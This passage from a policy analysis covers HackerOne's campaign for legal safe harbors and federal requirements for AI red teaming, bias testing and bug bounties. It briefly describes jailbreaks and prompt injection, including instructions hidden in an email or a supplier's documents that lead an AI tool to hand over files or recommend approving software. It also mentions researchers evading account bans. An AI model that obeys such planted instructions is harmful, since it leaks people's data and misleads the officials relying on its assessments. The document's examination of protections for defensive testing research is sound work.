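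- **New accounts:** Most district courts have held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even without authorization. Hacking the login system could be.
- **Rate limits:** A researcher who waits between requests is complying with the limit. Switching internet addresses to avoid it does not appear to be circumvention either.
- **Jailbreak prompts:** AI safeguards do not control access as a password does, because users can get past them with a nearly endless variety of ordinary prompts. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other.
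- **Fine-tuning:** Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to, so those safeguards are unlikely to count as an effective lock.

In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen welcomed the decision, saying it clearly states that jailbreak prompts, prompt injection and other common methods "do not violate Section 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* also lists prompt injection among the methods cleared.

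Both accounts go further than the U.S. Copyright Office did. Based on a thin record, the Register wrote that Section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply. She mentioned "jailbreak prompts" and "adversarial prompting" but not prompt injection, which often means hiding instructions in material an AI system will read, such as an email, so that the system follows them. Such an attack can make an AI agent hand over someone else's files. The Register did not consider that situation, so testers can't be sure the decision covers it.

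The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register has to consult, agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but not about jailbreaks. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention, and it supported an exemption.

The researchers' examples did little to help their case. One team left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of its main study, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions. Midjourney banned another researcher, who then opened two more accounts and finished the project. Company bans clearly hindered the research, but neither example involved anyone giving up because of Section 1201. The Register's conclusion is reasonable on that record, although research that people were too afraid to start is hard to document.

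As a fallback, NTIA had also suggested interpreting "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing exemption to include biased output. The Register declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption. Her decision mattered beyond copyright because the Justice Department's charging policy takes its definition of good-faith security research from the Copyright Office. If she had accepted NTIA's reading, it would have supported an argument by HackerOne that the charging policy already covered bias testing. HackerOne can still make that argument, because she did not rule that bias falls outside the definition.

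### HackerOne's requests to the Justice Department and the White House

On 16 April 2024, the day after Lynch's letter, HackerOne asked the Justice Department to do three things:

1. Extend the CFAA charging policy to good-faith AI red teaming for non-security harms, while continuing to exclude conduct such as extortion and copying large volumes of data.
2. Work with companies and civil society on shared expectations for independent testing, including how to disclose algorithmic flaws.
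3. Adapt the legal frameworks for sharing cybersecurity information so that organizations can also share information about the trustworthiness of AI.

Only the first request would directly change a researcher's risk of prosecution. The department responded publicly that autumn, when Nicole Argentieri, who led its Criminal Division, announced that it was revising its Vulnerability Disclosure Framework to address AI systems. HackerOne (2024) applauded the announcement, but the framework advises organizations on how to run disclosure programs, so revising it would not change the charging policy. It is unclear whether the department ever published the revision.

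HackerOne submitted comments to the White House science office on 27 October 2025, in response to an inquiry about regulations that hold back AI. It wrote that "no action has yet been taken" to protect broader AI research, and asked the office to lead several agencies in setting clear legal protections. It argued that these protections would lower barriers to innovation.

The charging policy does not appear to have changed since May 2022. The Justice Department's online manual still carried that version in May 2026, and no later amendment has been found. The Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on AI on 3 December 2026, but it covers how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance programs. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the department expects companies to detect and fix problems with their AI quickly, which gives them a reason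 to welcome outside testing. Uninvited testers still have reason to be cautious because a 2026 executive order made computer-crime enforcement a priority.

### What HackerOne's own safe harbor can promise

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can make to researchers. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorized work. HackerOne's help page *Safe Harbor* mentions tests of unintended outputs and safety bypasses, so researchers do not have to present a biased answer as a security flaw.

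The help page also advises companies against withdrawing protection retroactively or deciding alone whether research was in good faith. But adopting the safe harbor does not add systems to a company's testing program, so researchers still need to check which systems it includes.

The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. It cannot bind prosecutors, but it can help a researcher in a criminal case because the CFAA depends on whether the owner authorized the access. Section 1201 is harder to address because it depends on the copyright owner's permission. A bank that rents a model from another company may be unable to give that permission, a version of the problem HackerOne raised in March 2024.

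Researchers had asked for more protection in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that AI companies commit to not taking legal action against researchers and to not closing their accounts. HackerOne's "limited exemptions" from terms of service might cover account closures, but its announcement does not explicitly promise that researchers will keep their accounts.

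HackerOne's announcement names no company that has adopted the safe harbor, and the customers it lists have not necessarily done so. Customers have to opt in, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs. Adopters display a badge, so a researcher can check a particular program, but there is no public evidence of how widely companies have adopted the safe harbor. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep tighter control of their own research programs. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

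### A lending chatbot tested without permission

Suppose a bank's public chatbot gives loan estimates. A researcher opens several accounts under invented names that suggest different races, then asks for estimates using identical finances. The bank's terms forbid fake accounts, and the bank has not invited anyone to test the chatbot. The table shows the researcher's position at the start, after the bank sends a cease-and-desist letter, and if the bank had instead adopted HackerOne's safe harbor and included the chatbot in its program.

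| Risk | No permission | After a cease-and-desist letter | With the safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal CFAA charge | Unlikely, because breaking public terms of service is not enough | Possible, because the good-faith clause may not cover bias | Unlikely, because the bank authorized the test |
| Section 1201 claim | Unlikely for ordinary or jailbreak prompts | Still unlikely if the researcher uses valid credentials | Unlikely, but the bank cannot waive a model supplier's rights |
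| Civil suit | Possible | More likely | The bank has promised not to sue, but its supplier has not |
| State prosecution | Possible, depending on state law | More likely | The bank's permission helps but does not bind prosecutors |
| Losing the account | Possible | Likely | Depends on the exemption from the bank's terms |

The gap in the charging policy matters if the researcher continues after the letter, because prosecutors can then no longer treat the fake accounts as a mere breach of terms. Someone carefully testing whether the chatbot leaks customer records could still ask prosecutors to decline the case because the work was good-faith security research. The bias researcher would first have to persuade them that racial bias is a "security flaw or vulnerability".

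The researcher should also ask only for estimates and not submit a loan application under a false name. Knowingly giving a bank false information to influence a loan decision can be a separate federal crime, and neither the CFAA policy nor the bank's promise not to sue would prevent prosecution for it.

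## What HackerOne asked agencies to require and what they adopted

From 2024 to 2026, HackerOne asked federal agencies to write AI red teaming, flaw disclosure and bounties into their contracts, guidance and plans. Agencies accepted much of its general argument for testing, but few of the proposals that would send work to outside testers. The only binding red-teaming rule that HackerOne has counted as a success lasted about half a year.

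### Red-team results in government contracts

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that federal agencies must follow. In March 2024 it published a *Request for Information* (2024) in the Federal Register, asking for advice on buying AI. None of its ten questions mentioned red teaming, but OMB did ask which tests vendors should run and which ones agencies should run themselves. It also asked how agencies could avoid buying systems that produce harmful content or threaten civil rights.

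HackerOne replied on 29 April 2024, the last day for comments. No full copy of the filing has turned up, so its contents are known only from a summary by Woolslayer, HackerOne's policy counsel, in *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming*. Woolslayer wrote that the company had recommended red teaming, openness about red-teaming methods, and documentation of the specific harms and bias that agencies want to avoid.

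OMB issued its memorandum in autumn 2024. According to Woolslayer, agencies buying generative AI for general use across the organization had to contractually require vendors to document their red-team results. OMB also encouraged agencies to ask for results on nine categories of risk. Woolslayer said the memorandum reflected HackerOne's "core recommendations", but he matched only two of the three to the final text and did not say that OMB had required vendors to reveal their methods.

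As Woolslayer describes it, the rule covered the results but not who produced them, so a vendor could comply using its own employees. If an agency didn't ask about the nine categories, the vendor could choose which risks to report on. The rule might not have applied at all to a chatbot that a federal housing office bought for a single service, because the chatbot wasn't for general use.

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in spring 2025. Cohen noted in *Promotion of AI Use by Government and Enhancing Security Are Key Themes* that the two new memoranda still direct agencies to reduce risks to privacy and civil rights when they buy AI. Agencies must also follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as a system that affects access to services, and stop using it if it performs badly. The 2024 rule appears to have lapsed. Cohen did not list red-team results among the surviving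 requirements, and she urged agencies to add independent testing to their own plans, which would hardly be necessary if OMB still required it.

### Independent testers and bounties in NIST's drafts

In July 2024, NIST released the final version of its generative AI profile, a voluntary supplement to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile allows for red teams made up of experts, members of the public or both. On the same day, NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1, voluntary guidelines on the deliberate misuse of powerful models.

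The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), contained much that HackerOne wanted. The institute, part of NIST, advised developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent from the model developer". It also recommended bounties and a safe harbor in which developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed the disclosure policy or restrict their accounts. The promise about accounts is clearer than the one in HackerOne's own 2026 safe harbor.

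The draft also included a test for claims of safety. Before concluding that an attacker is unlikely to misuse a model, a developer should check that a well-resourced red team can't misuse it. The developer should then compare the team's skills, time and access with the attacker's, and allow for any gap. For instance, a developer whose testers had five days would have to consider what an attacker could do in five months.

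HackerOne commented on the draft on 9 September 2024, but the text of its comments has not been found. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, said in *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) that developers needed more specific recommendations on bounties, the attackers they should plan for, and how much risk is acceptable.

The next draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), weakened the advice on using outsiders. It made independence one factor in choosing a red team, alongside expertise, diversity of perspectives and freedom from conflicting incentives. A developer could now justify using its own specialists if they knew more about the risk. The draft kept the safe harbor and bounties, and added a suggestion that developers look to the practices of existing bug bounty programs. That suggestion helps companies that have run them, such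 as HackerOne, but it gives developers little detailed guidance.

Neither draft of AI 800-1 included the bias bounties that HackerOne had requested in February 2024. The first draft excluded bias and discrimination and referred developers to other guidance, including the generative AI profile. The second draft's bounties were for "model flaws", which the institute defined as problems that could lead to deliberate misuse.

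NIST closed comments on the second draft on 15 March 2025. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on updated guidelines* ends on that date, and no final version has been found. Agencies can use the draft's wording but can't cite it as final NIST guidance.

### Incentives for testing in the AI Action Plan

HackerOne also tried to get red teaming into the Trump administration's national AI strategy. It sent its comments to the White House science office on 14 March 2025, and again only the company's summary is available. Cohen, in *HackerOne Comments on the U.S. AI Action Plan*, listed three groups of requests:

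- incentives to red-team high-risk AI systems before deployment and periodically afterward
- standard processes for reporting AI flaws, with a safe harbor for independent researchers
- research funding for red-teaming methods, tools, test beds and training

Cohen did not say what the incentives would be. A tax credit, an advantage in bidding for contracts, and protection from lawsuits would have very different costs and effects.

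The July 2025 plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) contains no incentive for companies to red-team their systems, no bounty and no safe harbor for researchers. Its nearest equivalent to crowdsourced red teaming is a hackathon in which agencies would recruit "the best and brightest from U.S. academia" to test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses. That wording leaves out most of the professional hackers on HackerOne's platform.

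The plan recommends testbeds, but mainly for trying out new AI systems in realistic settings and bringing them to market. Its information-sharing proposals are closer to what HackerOne requested. It proposes creating a center where operators of critical infrastructure can exchange warnings about AI security threats, and having federal agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with companies. It also gives CAISI, NIST's AI testing center, a leading role in evaluating advanced models for national security risks.

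The plan moved away from HackerOne's earlier position on non-security harms by directing NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. The plan also ordered an inquiry into regulations, and HackerOne responded to that inquiry in October 2025 by again requesting legal protection.

### Mandatory testing at the Defense Department

HackerOne made its most demanding request in a June 2025 reply to the Defense Department, recommending that the department require red teaming before and after deployment for any AI system that influences software approval decisions (HackerOne, 2025).

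A second round of testing can catch weaknesses that appear after the first. Suppose a department plans to use an AI tool that reads a supplier's security documents and recommends whether to approve its software. An attacker could hide instructions in the documents that make the tool recommend approval. Testers might find this weakness before the department starts using the tool, but a later update could bring it back, or attackers could find a new way to exploit it.

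HackerOne also asked the department to require suppliers of these tools to maintain a VDP that accepts reports of both ordinary security flaws and model behavior that could distort a risk assessment. This request had good precedents, since federal rules from 2020 already required civilian agencies to maintain VDPs and a bill in Congress would have extended the requirement to government contractors. HackerOne cited no comparable precedent for mandatory red teaming.

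No known Defense Department document adopts either recommendation. The VDP request has had some success elsewhere. A White House order of 22 June 2026 on attacks against cryptography moved toward requiring VDPs from covered contractors, and HackerOne (2026) welcomed it as a step from best practice to requirement. But a contractor's VDP could accept only security flaws, which would exclude the distorted risk assessments that worried HackerOne.

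### Bug bounties in NIST's cybersecurity profile

The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI. In comments dated 29 January 2026, HackerOne welcomed the inclusion of red teaming and vulnerability disclosure but complained that NIST had ignored its March 2025 request to include bug bounties.

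HackerOne argued that bounties extend VDPs by giving outsiders a reason to keep testing systems already in use. It said they are "particularly effective" at finding AI problems that other tests may miss, such as leaked data and prompt injection. The filing contains no figures to support this. HackerOne suggested adding bounties as an option in the part of the framework on handling outside vulnerability reports.

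NIST has not explained the omission. One reason to leave bounties out is that an organization can receive and act on outside reports without paying for them, and a small one may not have the staff to handle the reports that payment attracts. Participants in a January 2026 workshop also asked NIST not to make the profile too specific, because detailed advice would soon go out of date. But the draft already includes red teaming, so briefly mentioning bounties as one possible method would hardly make it too detailed.

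NIST received more than 1,400 comments through the workshop and the public comment period. In May 2026 it held a working session on the division of responsibilities, AI supply chains, and the profile's format. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) did not include bounties among its topics, but the discussion of roles matters to anyone setting up a bounty. If a bank rents a model and a tester makes it leak data, the bank and the developer need to know which of them must investigate and fix the flaw.

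After NIST reviews the comments, the next version of the profile will be the formal first draft for public comment, so HackerOne will be able to argue for its requests again.

| HackerOne's request | What the official text contains | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OMB, April 2024: red teaming, open methods and named harms (HackerOne's summary only) | Vendors of general-use generative AI had to document red-team results; nine risk categories were optional | Replaced in 2025; the requirement appears to have lapsed |
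| NIST AI 800-1, September 2024: text of comments not found | Safe harbor and bounties recommended; testers' independence is one factor | Second draft; no final version found |
| AI Action Plan, March 2025: red-teaming incentives, safe harbor and research (HackerOne's summary only) | Academic hackathon, testbeds, government evaluations and vulnerability sharing | Published without the incentives or safe harbor |
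| Defense Department, June 2025: mandatory red teaming and VDPs for suppliers | No document adopting either found | A 2026 order moves toward VDPs for covered contractors |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile, January 2026: add bug bounties | Red teaming and disclosure included; bounties left out | NIST is reviewing comments |

### Influence and commercial interest

Woolslayer's statement that the OMB memorandum reflects HackerOne's recommendations may be accurate, but it doesn't show that HackerOne caused OMB to adopt them. President Biden's order had already called for recommendations to agencies on external testing. OMB also heard from many others. EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice's *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget’s Request for Information* (2024), which four other civil society groups signed, has the same date as HackerOne's response. The White House (2024) described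 a roundtable that August where OMB officials discussed AI procurement with outside participants. OMB had published questions rather than a draft, so nobody can compare its wording before and after the comments.

The same problem affects claims about NIST. NIST's published list of submissions to its 2024 request for information also includes ones from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If NIST's guidance resembles HackerOne's filing, it may also resemble dozens of others.

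HackerOne's influence is easier to judge in AI 800-1 because the institute published drafts before and after HackerOne commented. The first draft already included bounties and a safe harbor. In the second, the line about existing bug bounty programs was a change in HackerOne's favor, but the weaker advice on independence was not. NIST (2025) said it had received feedback from more than 70 experts, so someone else may have prompted even the favorable change. In the Cyber AI Profile, NIST included red teaming and disclosure, which have many supporters, and left out bounties, the item closest to HackerOne's core business. HackerOne seems to do best when agencies have other reasons to adopt what it asks for.

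HackerOne has unusual access. Cohen was once OMB's general counsel, and the company attended White House meetings in May 2026 about a forthcoming executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Such meetings may matter more than written comments, but their effect can't be determined without a public record of what HackerOne asked for.

Groups that don't sell testing services have made proposals similar to HackerOne's, so the company's financial interest doesn't settle whether its requests are sound. RAND wanted better guidance on bounties, and the Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress create bounties for AI flaws and protect independent researchers. The Federation argued that small corporate safety teams can't examine the full range of risks in general-purpose AI. Its proposal also serves an interested group, because it is aimed at university researchers, who would benefit from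 the money and protection.

This support strengthens the case for independent testing, but it is not evidence that agencies should require a commercial bounty or pay a platform to run one. An agency can protect itself by specifying the independence, skills and reporting it needs, then letting universities, nonprofits and HackerOne's competitors bid for the work.

### Executive Order 14409 and the backlog of flaws

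President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directed the Treasury to work with cybersecurity and intelligence officials on a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Government agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would use it to coordinate how they find, confirm and fix flaws. The White House has since created the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* by the law firm Wiley.

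Cohen's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* was HackerOne's response on the day of the order. She wrote that advanced AI models were finding vulnerabilities faster than organizations could deal with them. Submissions to HackerOne had risen 92% in a year, and serious findings were also increasing. Repairs lagged "by a wide margin", though she gave no figures for them. In her view, the hard part is now confirming reports, deciding which matter most and fixing the flaws before attackers use them.

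Earlier, in April 2026, HackerOne (2026) said that submissions had grown 76% in a year and that it had confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable, a rate that had held steady. Suppose an organization used to receive 1,000 reports a year, 250 of them exploitable. After 76% growth at the same rate, it would receive 1,760 reports, including 440 exploitable ones. Its engineers would have 190 more flaws to fix, and its reviewers would have 570 more reports to work through that they could not confirm as exploitable.

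HackerOne has a commercial interest in this diagnosis too. It published the April figures when it launched a service for validating reports, and it included the 92% figure in its announcement of a new platform that it promised would close the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. Still, the wave of AI-generated reports to GitHub's bug bounty showed that the problem is real.

If repairs are the bottleneck, paying more people to look for flaws could make matters worse. Each new report takes time away from fixing earlier flaws, and a store of confirmed but unfixed flaws is valuable to any attacker who gets into it. Four months before the order, HackerOne had urged NIST to recommend bug bounties because they encourage continuous testing. In her June post, Cohen asked for legal protection for companies that share information with the clearinghouse, and for grants to help organizations validate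 and repair flaws. She also repeated HackerOne's request that federal contractors maintain VDPs, but did not mention bounties or AI red teaming.

These positions are compatible if an organization can handle the reports a bounty generates. HackerOne's 2024 warning that red teaming can't replace vulnerability management has become more important. Before opening a bounty, an agency should know who will check the reports, how quickly the vendor must fix serious flaws and who will test the fixes. It could start with a small invited group and expand once the vendor is meeting its deadlines.

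The backlog is also a weaker argument against testing for non-security harms. HackerOne's figures cover vulnerability submissions, and the clearinghouse deals with software flaws, so neither is evidence that companies receive too many reports of discriminatory advice. Kucenko and colleagues found few programs that pay for such reports. For the housing chatbot, an agency might reasonably limit new reports about leaks until the vendor has fixed the known ones, while still paying outsiders to run the surname comparison.
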